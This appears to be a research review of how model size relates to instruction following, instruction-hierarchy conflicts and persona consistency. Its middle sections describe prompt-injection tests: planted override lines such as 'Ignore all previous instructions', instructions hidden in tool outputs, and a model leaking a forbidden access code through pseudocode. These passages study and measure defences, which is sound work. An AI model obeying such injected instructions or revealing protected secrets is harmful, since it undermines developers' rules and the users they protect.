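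| Test | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 44.0 | 78.6 | 89.8 | 91.5 | 95.0 |
| IFBench | 21.0 | 41.3 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 76.5 |

In log-odds, the slopes are 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 on IFEval and 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4 on IFBench. Scores rise fastest among the small models and then more slowly, so neither curve turns upward at 2 billion parameters.

Farajidizaji and Raina turned thinking off, which affects the scores. Qwen reports that the two smallest models score 52.1 and 61.2 percent on IFEval without thinking. Thinking lowers the smallest model's score and raises the next one's by 17 points, so the gap between them grows from 9 points to 35. Someone who tested only with thinking might therefore report a threshold between the two sizes.

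The smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, scores 21.6 percent on IFBench without thinking, according to Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 0.8B (Non-reasoning)*, which reprints figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The same site gives 29.1 percent for Qwen3.5 2B and 33.3 percent for Qwen3.5 4B. Between 2 and 4 billion parameters, the IFBench score rises by only 0.2 in log-odds, compared with 2.2 to 3.5 on the multiple-choice and sentiment tests, so the larger gains on those tests did not come from better instruction following in general.

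*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) offers a closer comparison because its instructions also change how a model should answer a familiar question. A model might have to print the correct option in capitals, add one to it if it is a number, or list only the wrong options in order. Unlike the multiple-choice tests of Qwen3.5, *KCIF* required a specific reply, and models reasoned step by step before giving it. The full benchmark has more than 100,000 items, so even very low scores are fairly precise.

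| Qwen2.5 model | Right letter, no extra instruction | Exact match with instructions | Slope of exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 36% | 3.8% | |
| 3B | 44% | 12.8% | 1.3 |
| 7B | 55% | 19.2% | 0.4 |
| 14B | 75% | 28.2% | 0.5 |
| 32B | 79% | 41.9% | 0.5 |
| 72B | 81% | 44.9% | 0.1 |

The rise is again steepest between the two smallest models. Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 1.5, 9.5, 16.5 and 37.0 percent, with slopes of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3 between successive sizes. If the family had a threshold at 3 billion parameters, scores should stay flat below that size and then climb. Part of the rise comes from larger models knowing more answers, but Murthy and colleagues also report the share of its plain score that each model lost when it had to follow an instruction. In the Qwen2.5 family, that loss shrank from 90.5 percent in the smallest model to 69.7 percent in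 the next and 37.3 percent in the largest.

Models with similar exact-match scores can also fail in different ways. The smallest Qwen2.5 and Llama models scored about the same on instructions to change the text of an answer. But nearly half of the Llama model's replies contained errors that the scoring program could not classify, which Murthy and colleagues take as a sign of severe failure. The Qwen model made more recognizable mistakes in following the instruction.

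*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) plots results from about 7,000 models against pre-training compute. For each test, including IFEval, it estimates the score that only 2 percent of models with a given amount of compute exceed. A smooth S-shaped curve described this upper limit about as well as a more flexible one that could bend in several places. Averaged over six tests, the S-curve was slightly better calibrated on later models. At 10²⁴ operations, the limit for IFEval on this curve is 83 percent. Since the curve follows the best models from many families, it could easily miss a bend within one family. But it shows no obvious jump, at any amount of compute, in what developers can achieve after post-training.

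### When larger models did worse

Researchers were studying instructions that go against a model's habits before most of these models existed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models, meaning those trained with more compute, do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe 99 submissions and 11 winners in *Inverse Scaling*. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, most of which had no post-training.

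Several winners resemble the Qwen3.5 tests. One asked models to end a quotation beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", and larger models were more likely to finish it with "fonder". Another redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. A third, called NeQA, added "not" to questions from OpenBookQA, as in "A beagle is not a type of", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models scored near chance, while many larger ones scored below it because they answered as if the "not" were absent.

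McKenzie and colleagues explain results like NeQA's by proposing that the real task contains an easier one. The smallest models can do neither. Larger models learn the easier task, which here is answering the original question, and so get the real one wrong more consistently. Even larger models might learn the real task, which would make the curve U-shaped. The Qwen3.5 results on OpenBookQA fit this explanation, with compliance of 29, 16 and 69 percent at the three smallest sizes. If this explanation is right, the turn near 2 billion parameters is where instruction following starts to improve faster than question answering, but not necessarily where models become able to follow the instruction.

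*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found U-shaped curves on some of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, although even the best models often performed close to chance. It also reported that giving models worked examples or having them reason step by step could change the curve's shape.

Pass/fail scoring can't explain every reversal. In a prize task called Prompt Injection, models had to repeat or capitalize sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. One of the sentences was an instruction to ignore the earlier instructions and list the seven dwarfs. McKenzie and colleagues scored this task by loss, a continuous measure. Loss fell until about 10²¹ operations of training compute, as models learned to copy the sentence. It then rose in every model series as they began to follow the planted instruction. Some of the worst results came from large models that had been trained to follow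 instructions.

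## Whether small models cannot rank instructions or rank them differently

A small model that follows the user when instructions conflict may be unable to rank instructions, or it may rank them in an order its developer did not intend. Only an inability would support a capability threshold. A model that obeyed the user in every conflict would score zero on conflict compliance, even though it distinguished the two sources of instructions every time. Several models with 7 to 70 billion parameters seem to rank instructions in a different order than intended. For models smaller than about 4 billion, there is too little evidence to tell.

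### What a system message adds

Balp-Straffon and colleagues designed their test of eight models to separate a model's treatment of system messages from its other habits. Each of their 41 conflicts pairs two instructions that no reply can satisfy at once, such as answering in English or in Spanish, or beginning with "Hello" or "Greetings". They combined every conflict with 50 everyday tasks, under four conditions:

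- The system message contains one instruction, and the user message contains only the task.
- The user message contains one instruction and the task, and there is no system message.
- The system message contains one instruction, and the user message contains the opposite one and the task.
- The user message contains both instructions and the task.

They also swapped the instructions so that each came from the system message in half of the trials. For the split conflicts, they tried five wordings of the system message with five of the user message, bringing the total to 114,800 prompts per model.

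The earlier figure of at least 94 percent for instructions given alone is slightly inflated. For 27 of the 41 conflicts, the checking program gave a graded score, such as the share of letters in capitals. The researchers chose a pass mark for each model and conflict, partly to maximize accuracy on instructions given alone.

Because of the swapping, a model that ignored the source would follow the system message in half of the conflicts. Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest scorer, followed it in only 10 percent, so its choices must have depended on where an instruction appeared. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call their measure of the system message's own contribution, mentioned earlier, the System Authority Delta:

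delta = C − D

C is the share of plainly worded split conflicts in which the model follows the system message. D is how often it follows the same instruction when both conflicting instructions are in one user message and that instruction comes first.

Suppose model A follows the system message in 60 percent of conflicts and follows the same instructions 58 percent of the time when they come from the user, for a delta of 0.02. Model B follows the system message in 35 percent of conflicts and the same instructions 10 percent of the time when they come from the user, for a delta of 0.25. Only model B gives system messages much extra weight, even though model A has higher conflict compliance.

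| Model | System Authority Delta | Replies that mention the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | 5.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 | 34.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | 6.3% |

A model that could not distinguish system messages from user messages should have a delta near zero. The two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B have clearly negative deltas, so they were less likely to follow an instruction when it was moved into the system message. They may give priority to the latest message, or to the message that contains the task. Either rule would rank instructions consistently, but a model could apply it without having learned what system messages are for.

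These differences do not follow model size. Llama-3.3-70B has nearly nine times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, but their deltas are almost the same. Both deltas are far below that of Gemma 4 E4B, which has fewer active parameters than either Llama model.

Gemma 3 27B has a delta near zero because of its chat template, not its ability. The template, the format that turns a conversation into a single text, has no separate system role and puts the developer's instructions into the user's message. The model therefore receives nearly the same text whether or not the researchers split the conflict. Its responses often pointed out the contradiction, but the text didn't reliably show which instruction came from the developer. A larger model with the same template would have the same problem.

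### What three sizes of Gemma can show

The rising deltas in the Gemma 4 family are good evidence that the larger models give system messages more weight, but they do not show that E2B is below a threshold. If it were, deltas would be flat below that threshold, and the family has no model smaller than E2B to test this. A smaller Gemma might have a delta of zero or, like the Llama models, a negative delta. If the delta were negative, E2B would just be the point where a rising line crosses zero.

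It is also unclear whether the delta jumps just above E2B or follows a curve that gradually flattens. Per doubling of total parameters, it increases by about 0.32 between E2B and E4B and by 0.13 between E4B and 31B, which fits either explanation. Converting the results to log-odds could help, but this requires both of the rates behind each delta. A delta of 0.19 could be a rise from 50 to 69 percent, which is 0.8 in log-odds, or from 80 to 99 percent, which is 3.2.

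Training may also differ between the sizes. Gemma 4 31B usually follows the system message without commenting on the conflict, while E4B comments on the conflict more often and follows the system message less. Balp-Straffon and colleagues note that this difference would fit stronger training on the instruction hierarchy in the largest model.

The most direct check would be to train E2B on conflicting instructions and test it again. If its delta rose to E4B's level, the original model had enough parameters. Similar training helped the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model considerably, as described earlier, but that result doesn't show what a model half its size could learn.

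### Signals inside a model that obeys the user

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tested whether Llama-3.1-8B lacked any internal signal about conflicts. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to predict from the end of the prompt which instruction the reply would follow. The probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) of 0.97, compared with 0.80 for a classifier given only surface features of the prompt, such as which conflict and wordings it used. The corresponding figures were 0.95 and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.93 and 0.77 for gpt-oss-20b. On a subset of four conflicts, shifting Llama's internal values in a direction derived from such probes raised its compliance from 0.13 to 0.53.

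The shift is better evidence of ability than the probe, because it made the model obey the system message far more often without adding any parameters. The probe may only detect what the model is about to write. A model that is going to answer in Spanish must represent that choice somewhere, whether or not it has compared the authority of two sources. Balp-Straffon and colleagues accept that high accuracy was to be expected, so they compared the probe with surface features instead of with chance.

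Their other results also make it seem unlikely that the models have a single internal signal for rank. Probes trained on one category of conflict had an average accuracy on other categories of 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B, which is no better than chance, and 0.56 in gpt-oss-20b. The models may settle a conflict about language quite differently from one about formatting.

Earlier work on the same Llama model had less success in changing its behavior. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) estimated how far the words of each instruction pushed the model towards the first token of its reply. The system's and user's instructions pushed in opposite directions in 26 percent of prompts, compared with 16 percent for majority and minority opinions. In these clashes, the system's instruction prevailed only 11 percent of the time, while the majority opinion prevailed 72 percent of the time. The model apparently registered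 conflicts with the system message more often but still usually resolved them in the user's favor.

Zeng then tried to make the model treat a system message the way it treats majority opinion, by adding the average difference in internal values between the two kinds of conflict. In a small test with conflicting word limits, this made replies shorter whether the system or the user had asked for brevity. The direction of the shift evidently matters, and the model's similar handling of majority opinion was not enough to find a useful one.

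### Large models that need to be told the ranking

Very large models can also do poorly at ranking instructions, so a lack of parameters is probably not the main reason for failure. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations for HiddenLayer, an AI security company. When system and user instructions conflicted, Qwen3 235B scored 60.4 percent, while Gemma 4 31B, with about an eighth as many parameters, scored 92.3 percent without written reasoning. The Qwen model passed 94.8 percent of similar tests that had no conflict, so poor instruction following explains little of its low score.

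Stricter wording raised Qwen3 235B's compliance with the system's rule from 33.1 to 70.6 percent in 99 matched scenarios. The plain system message simply stated the rule. The stricter one also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, and added clauses such as a ban on encoded answers. Some of the gain may come from the extra detail, but a model that more than doubles its score after a change of wording must already have had much of the ability it seemed to lack in the plain test.

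An even stricter version told models exactly how to refuse, and they passed only if they kept the rule and gave that refusal. Qwen3 235B's pass rate rose again, to 82.0 percent, but DeepSeek V3.1's fell from 88.6 to 41.1 percent. DeepSeek did not necessarily break the original rule more often, since it could now also fail by not giving the specified refusal.

The benchmark also includes instructions hidden in tool outputs, which a model should not obey. McCauley and colleagues varied how clearly the system message warned the model about untrusted content in these tests.

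| Model | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, reasoning | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |

Without a warning, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite looked equally weak. Grok could disregard planted instructions when told that they had no authority. Nova still scored low after a detailed warning, which is better evidence that it lacks the ability, or at least has a habit that prompting can't easily change. Qwen3 235B had the same problem, so this kind of failure isn't limited to small models.

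Llama-3.1-8B resembles Nova in this respect. One wording tested by Balp-Straffon and colleagues told models that the system's instruction took absolute priority over anything from the user. Compared with plain wording, it raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B, so an explicit instruction was not enough to remove that model's preference for the user. The user's wording had more influence, and both Llama models' compliance fell to 2 percent or less when the user began with "Ignore all previous instructions".

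### Identifying, resolving and carrying out

When instructions conflict, a model can fail because it overlooks one, picks the wrong one to follow, or picks the right one but does not follow it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, Nvidia, 2026) calls these failures of identification, resolution and realization. It sorts the failures of three models that write out their reasoning: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

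They took conflicts from Zhang and colleagues' IHEval benchmark and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the user's conflicting request. They scored the replies with IHEval's own checking programs. For each failure, they used another model to find the earliest mistake in the written reasoning. Reasoning that never mentioned the system message's rule, for example, was classed as a failure of identification. At each length, they tested 541 conflicts over rules such as word counts and 1,860 over safety matters such as keeping a password secret.

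Longer conversations generally led to more failures, and the type of failure changed. On the rule conflicts, the Qwen model mostly failed at resolution when the two messages were adjacent, and increasingly failed at identification as the system message got further away. The resolution failures fit Zheng and colleagues' earlier finding that a short reminder about precedence greatly helped the same model on single-exchange conflicts. A reminder should help a model that has found both instructions but ranked them wrongly.

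On safety conflicts, Claude mainly failed at realization. In one example of this failure, a system message forbade a model to reveal an access code, and the user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning included the point that the reply must not contain the access code, but the model then put the access code in the pseudocode.

In a separate experiment, Gemma 4 31B could recognize a conflict between instructions but often followed the lower-priority one. The system message told it to respond only in English, and the user's last message asked it to rewrite its previous response in French. The model kept to English 61.7 percent of the time with one inserted exchange and never with eight. But when Kariyappa and Suh asked it whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every conversation length.

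The same gap appeared in the wider set of rule conflicts. Gemma detected 539 of 541 conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in only one of 541 compatible requests. When the researchers had models check their own drafts and rewrite any that broke a higher-priority rule, failures on rule conflicts fell by between 81 and 99 percent in Gemma, Claude and GPT-5.3.

Kariyappa and Suh caution that written reasoning is not a perfect record of what a model computes, so their three categories are approximate. They also tested no small models. It would be useful to ask a model like E2B the question they put to Gemma. If E2B reliably spotted conflicts and still obeyed the user, its problem would be ranking the instructions or acting on the ranking. If it could not spot them, the case for a missing ability would be much stronger. How often a model mentions conflicts unprompted is a poor substitute for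 this test, because Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b almost never mention them, yet their deltas have opposite signs.

### A limit in load is not a limit in size

The English-to-French result involves a single model, so its size cannot explain why compliance fell to zero. The load changed, meaning how much the model had to keep track of at once. A size limit would be a parameter count below which a model cannot rank even two instructions in a short prompt, whereas a load limit is the point at which a given model, large or small, faces more conflicts or a longer conversation than it can handle.

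Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind IHEval, measured one kind of load with the ManyIH-Bench benchmark in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. Each prompt labels its instructions with up to 12 numbered priority levels and includes the rule that the lower number takes priority. A model therefore only has to apply the ranking given in the prompt, and doesn't need to have learned that system messages outrank user messages.

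In one task, a model must write a short Python function while following 12 style rules. The level 1 rule calls for one software license, the level 2 rule for a different one, and the level 10 rule for no license. Other rules conflict over quotation marks, the length of variable names and whether to label data types. Six of the 12 rules still apply once the conflicts are resolved, and a function passes only if it follows all six and works correctly.

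Ten models attempted 853 tasks, about half of them coding tasks like this one. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's report of over 99 percent for GPT-5 on some tests with two levels. Some of the automatic checks were faulty, but the researchers estimate a model could still pass at least 80 percent.

Three versions of the coding tasks isolated the effect of load. One had six levels and no conflicts, one had eight levels and about four conflicts, and one had 12 levels and about ten conflicts. Programs had to follow six rules in every version, so the decline from adding rules, described earlier, could not explain a lower score. From the easiest version to the hardest, accuracy fell by between 6.8 points (Qwen3.5-9B) and 24.1 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

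Conflicts lowered the smaller model's pass rate by fewer percentage points than Sonnet's, but by a larger proportion. Qwen3.5-9B passed 8.4 percent of the hardest tasks, so it must have passed only about 15 percent of those without any conflict, which is a 45 percent drop. Sonnet went from about 63 to 39 percent, a 38 percent drop. The Qwen model also failed about 85 percent of the tasks when it had nothing to rank, so its low score on the full test is weak evidence about whether it can rank instructions.

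Scores on the hardest version rise with size in the Qwen3.5 family:

| Model | Code works | All six rules followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.8% | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.7% | 13.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65.3% | 31.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.4% | 48.2% | 41.0% |

In log-odds, the share of programs that follow all six rules increases by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 per doubling of size, with no sign of a jump. Guessing may inflate the smallest model's figure. In the example above, three of the disagreements have two sides and the one about licenses has three, so a model that chose a side at random each time and carried out its choices perfectly would follow all six surviving rules in 1 of 24 attempts, or about 4 percent. The 4-billion model's 7.7 percent is not far above that, so the true curve could be steeper among the smallest models.

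Reasoning can raise the load a model can handle without any change in its size. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5 percent of the coding tasks with reasoning off and 60.9 percent at the highest setting. The two Claude models did worse at the low setting than with reasoning off, then improved at higher settings. With reasoning off, they had worked through the conflicts in the visible reply, but they stopped doing so at the low setting.

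A tester who gives models of different sizes the same number of conflicting instructions can easily mistake a limit on how many conflicts a model can handle for an inability to rank instructions at all. If a small model can handle two conflicts and a large one ten, a test with five will seem to show that only models above a certain size can rank instructions, although both can. Evidence for a real minimum size would have to show a small model doing no better than chance on short prompts with a single conflict and a clearly stated ranking.

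## Persona consistency across wordings and repeated tests

Larger models answer personality questionnaires more consistently than smaller ones, but the improvement appears gradual. Even very large models change some answers when the question order changes. Questionnaires are useful for finding thresholds because they record graded ratings instead of passes and failures. To hold a persona, however, a model must adopt it as well as answer consistently.

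### Seventy-one statements in 250 orders

The largest study of this kind is by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They built a framework called PERSIST and used it to test 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. The models rated 71 statements from two psychological questionnaires, such as "Is talkative", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came one at a time, with the earlier statements and answers still in the conversation.

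Each model took the test 250 times, with the statements in a different random order each time. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, was zero, so each model always gave its most probable rating, and only the order could change its answers.

For each statement, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the 250 ratings. In the default assistant persona, the average standard deviation fell as model size increased (p < 0.001, so chance alone would rarely produce so strong a correlation), but it was still above 0.3 in models with more than 400 billion parameters. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3, while one that picks ratings at random has one of about 1.4. The largest models' ratings are therefore far from random, although an average of 0.3 could also mean that most answers never change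 and a few change a lot.

Tosato and colleagues also measured perplexity, which here is 1 divided by the probability a model gave to its answer, so a probability of 50 percent gives a perplexity of 2. Perplexity did not change with size (p = 0.93), so larger models were more consistent without giving their answers higher probabilities. This is possible because a model that gives "4" a probability of 70 percent in every order has the same perplexity as one that gives 70 percent to "4" in some orders and to "2" in others.

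### Could the scoring hide or create a jump?

PERSIST discarded a whole run if it contained a single invalid answer, such as a word instead of a number. This rule made practically no difference in the scaling experiments, where the appendix gives the share of discarded runs as 0.00 percent. If small models had often given invalid answers, the study would have counted only their better runs, which might have created an apparent threshold.

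*Personality at Scale*, a 2024 study by Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, some of whom also worked on PERSIST, found a cutoff: models with fewer than 5 billion parameters often gave invalid answers. The study presented many of the statements in batches of 11 and required a numbered list of ratings. PERSIST asked for one digit at a time and didn't have this problem, even though both studies tested Qwen2.5-3B, so the cutoff probably came from the answer format. Gemma 2 2B was the one small model that gave usable answers in 2024, but only after the researchers replaced its "N/A" answers with 2.5. Using the same number every time would also make a model look more consistent.

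The ratings are coarser than they seem because at temperature zero only the most probable one counts. Suppose changing the order can shift the log-odds between "4" and "5" by up to 1 in either direction. If a small change in the model raises its usual log-odds in favor of "4" from 0.9 to 1.1, it will go from sometimes switching to "5" to never switching, and the standard deviation for that statement will drop to zero. Averaging over 71 statements smooths out most such drops. Since PERSIST also recorded probabilities, calculating each model's average rating from them would avoid the problem.

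Large models can also look more stable because their ratings are near the ends of the scale. As models got larger, they described themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic, often beyond the normal human range. Tosato and colleagues warn that this may reduce variability through a ceiling effect. For example, suppose reordering the questions would raise a rating by one point in a tenth of runs and lower it by one point in another tenth. If the usual rating is 3 on a five-point scale, the standard deviation is 0.45. If it is 5, the rating can't go any higher, and the standard deviation is 0.30. The measured spread is a third smaller, although the model is just as susceptible to reordering.

 

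The published statistics show little about the shape of the trend. The correlation with size uses only rank order, so standard deviations of 0.90, 0.73, 0.56 and 0.39 at four sizes would give the same correlation as 0.90, 0.88, 0.40 and 0.39, even though the second series drops sharply between the second and third sizes. The results for each family appear in graphs, with no table for calculating slopes. In the extended version of the paper, Tosato and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic and report no threshold for stability.

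In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) give figures for three sizes of Llama. They assigned each model a persona and had it answer surveys, write essays and social media posts, and chat. For the written tasks, GPT-4o judged which traits the text expressed. They measured consistency by entropy, which is 0 if every response shows the same trait and 1 if the responses are evenly split. They treated neutral responses as random, so a model could not score well by showing no persona.

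| Assigned persona | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Occupation | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Personality | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Political stance | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Average entropy falls by 0.13 between 3 and 8 billion parameters and by only 0.01 between 8 and 70 billion. This bend marks where improvement levels off, not where an ability appears. The three models also come from different Llama releases, so their training may differ. Ministral-8B, from another family, averaged 0.38, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

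### Rewording, conversation history and reasoning

PERSIST also compared reordering with rewording, using 100 paraphrases of each statement. Rewording caused more variability than reordering in the four models with 50 billion parameters or more (p < 0.01), but the two did not clearly differ in the 19 smaller models. Large models may still be less sensitive to wording than small ones. For example, if a small model has a standard deviation of 0.8 under both changes, and a large model has 0.35 under reordering and 0.45 under rewording, only the large model shows an increase, but its answers still vary less. The evidence for a trend with size is also weak (p = 0.07).

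Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation, rather than asking each question in a new one, made the smaller models more variable and the four largest less so. *Personality at Scale* had found a similar reversal and suggested that models above 70 billion parameters might process context in a qualitatively different way. A gradual trend could also produce this reversal, because an effect that changes steadily from harmful to helpful must cross zero somewhere. The researchers chose the boundary of 50 billion parameters that separates the two groups.

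Reasoning before answering usually increased variability. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, variability rose with the amount of reasoning, and in the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models it was higher with reasoning on. Tosato and colleagues suggest that models produce different justifications in each run and so reach different conclusions. The experiment used a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models work poorly at zero. A model that reasons first makes a random choice at every token, so its answers have more chances to diverge than those of a model that answers directly and randomly chooses only the digit.

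Models playing a Buddhist monk or a teacher were more consistent than the default assistant. Models playing a person with schizophrenia were less consistent, and an antisocial persona made no significant difference. Of these two clinical personas, only the schizophrenia one supports the abstract's statement that misaligned personas increase variability, and even that result is ambiguous because erratic answers might be in character.

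*Personality at Scale* reported a spike in variability around 32 billion parameters for the schizophrenia persona. Only one of its models, Qwen2.5-32B, was that size, so the spike may be specific to that model.

### Personas in multiple-choice tests

*Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested whether models with personas gave the same answers to about 5,000 multiple-choice questions when the test settings changed. The 41 personas included occupations, demographic groups and a control with no persona. Each model answered under 48 settings, which combined four wordings of the persona, four question formats and three temperatures.

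The table shows two of their measures. The accuracy gap is the average difference in accuracy between two settings, in percentage points. The last column is the share of questions missed in at least one setting, out of those answered correctly in at least one other.

| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy gap | Not always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.1% | 3.7 | 99.96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 3.0 | 78.3% |
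| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8% | 1.0 | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 1.6 | 52.8% |

The last column is an all-or-nothing score, because a single mistake in 48 attempts makes a question count as unstable. If a model had a 95 percent chance of answering correctly on each attempt, independently of the others, about 91 percent of questions would count as unstable. With a 99 percent chance, the share would fall to about 38 percent. The drop between the small and medium models is therefore weak evidence of a jump in consistency.

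The accuracy gap is a better measure for this purpose. In Qwen2.5, it fell by 85 percent between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, then rose slightly at 14 billion. In Llama, it fell by only 19 percent between 1 and 8 billion. If stability had a general size threshold, the changes in the two families should have been more similar. However, two or three sizes per family are too few to locate a change exactly.

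Much of this instability has little to do with personas. The format of the question affected it more than the wording of the persona or the temperature did, and results were similar across categories of persona. Guerra-Solano and Li acknowledge that their measures capture instability in a setting with personas but don't isolate what the personas cause.

The best and worst personas for Llama-3.2-1B changed between a stable setting and an unstable one, and the other models showed similar patterns. A researcher who used only one setting might report that a persona improves accuracy when another prompt format would have reversed the result.

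### Moral judgments under role-play

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, separated how much a model's answers vary within a persona from how much they vary between personas. They gave 15 models 100 personas and a 30-question survey of moral views, with ratings from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times in each persona, at a temperature of 0.1. They defined

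robustness R = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated ratings within a persona)

susceptibility S = average standard deviation, between personas, of the mean rating

The table lists the series that include models of different sizes, with the models in each series ordered from smallest to largest. Several developers do not publish parameter counts, so only the size order within each series is known.

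| Series | Robustness | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5: Haiku, Sonnet | 92, 108 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5: Flash Lite, Flash | 28, 10 | 0.81, 1.04 |
| GPT-4.1: Nano, Mini, full | 12, 11, 14 | 0.72, 0.83, 0.82 |
| GPT-4o: Mini, full | 13, 10 | 0.66, 0.79 |
| Grok 4: Fast, full | 3.3, 3.3 | 0.92, 0.77 |
| Llama 4: Scout, Maverick | 4.6, 4.4 | 0.67, 0.71 |

Model family accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the logarithm of robustness, while size had no consistent effect. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness depends mainly on post-training. That is plausible, but families also differ in their pre-training data and architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate post-training. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) also found differences between families, with Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 models expressing more stable values than LLaMA-2 and Phi models.

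The robustness scores exaggerate some of these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 11 times as high as GPT-4o, but their average standard deviations are only 0.01 and 0.10 on a five-point range. The low temperature also magnifies small differences in preference. If a model gives two neighboring ratings probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, so the model picks the preferred rating 98 percent of the time and has a robustness of about 8. With a 70 to 30 split, its robustness would be about 69.

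There is at most weak evidence that larger models are more susceptible to personas. Susceptibility rose by 0.056 per step up in size, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Grok showed the opposite trend, and the two Claude models were almost equally susceptible. The estimate treats DeepSeek V3.1 as a larger version of V3, although it is a later release. Leaving out that pair lowers the estimate only to 0.051.

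### Adopting a persona is not instability

High susceptibility may be what a user wants. One persona in the moral survey gave respect for authority an average rating of 4.6, and another gave it 1.6, compared with about 2.6 for models with no persona. A model that gave the same rating in all three cases would be very consistent but bad at playing personas. If larger models adopt personas more fully, their answers will differ more between personas, and a tester who treats all variation as instability would conclude they had become less stable.

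Multiplying susceptibility by robustness gives a simple way to distinguish adoption from noise:

S × R = spread between personas / spread within a persona

This ratio is about 81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.6 for Grok 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most susceptible model in the study, but it still varies ten times as much between personas as within one. Across all 15 models, susceptibility and robustness were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), so more susceptible models were not generally less consistent within a persona.

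Whether a persona should change a model's answer also depends on the question. A religious persona might reasonably change the model's views on purity, but it should not change how the model does algebra. Guerra-Solano and Li make this distinction for demographic personas and treat their effects on maths scores as bias.

A model can also adopt a persona consistently but inaccurately. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, scores for five of the six models typically varied by only 2 to 4 percent of their average between conversations, and 30 percent of item and condition combinations gave exactly the same score in all 50 runs. The models did respond to the persona, because a healthy version scored near the bottom of the scale. But their symptom scores were higher than the published scores for the cases they were simulating, an error that more repetitions of the test would not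 have revealed.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that models adopted their personas strongly and consistently in the ADHD experiment. On a scale from 0 to 36, models given personas with low, moderate and high symptom levels rated themselves 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 on average. Models that rated the narratives gave average scores of 0.4, 15.6 and 20.0. The assigned persona explained 92.3 percent of the variance in self-ratings, compared with 0.5 percent for prompt wording and 0.3 percent for the choice of model.

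These percentages depend on how different the personas are. With personas as far apart as 1 and 29, almost any other effect will look small. The moderate persona scored 21.1 when the prompt described its symptoms in words and 15.1 when the prompt used numerical ratings, a gap larger than the usual variation between runs. For the high persona, the numerical version scored slightly higher. The analysis estimated one overall effect for each wording, so these opposite effects partly canceled out.

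The experiment also gives reason to be cautious about questionnaires. With no persona, models rated their own ADHD symptoms at 14.7 on average, but the models reading their narratives rated the symptoms at only 2.2. PERSIST relies entirely on self-ratings, so it may measure how consistently models fill in a form more than how consistently they behave. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, question whether personality tests designed for people apply to language models at all.

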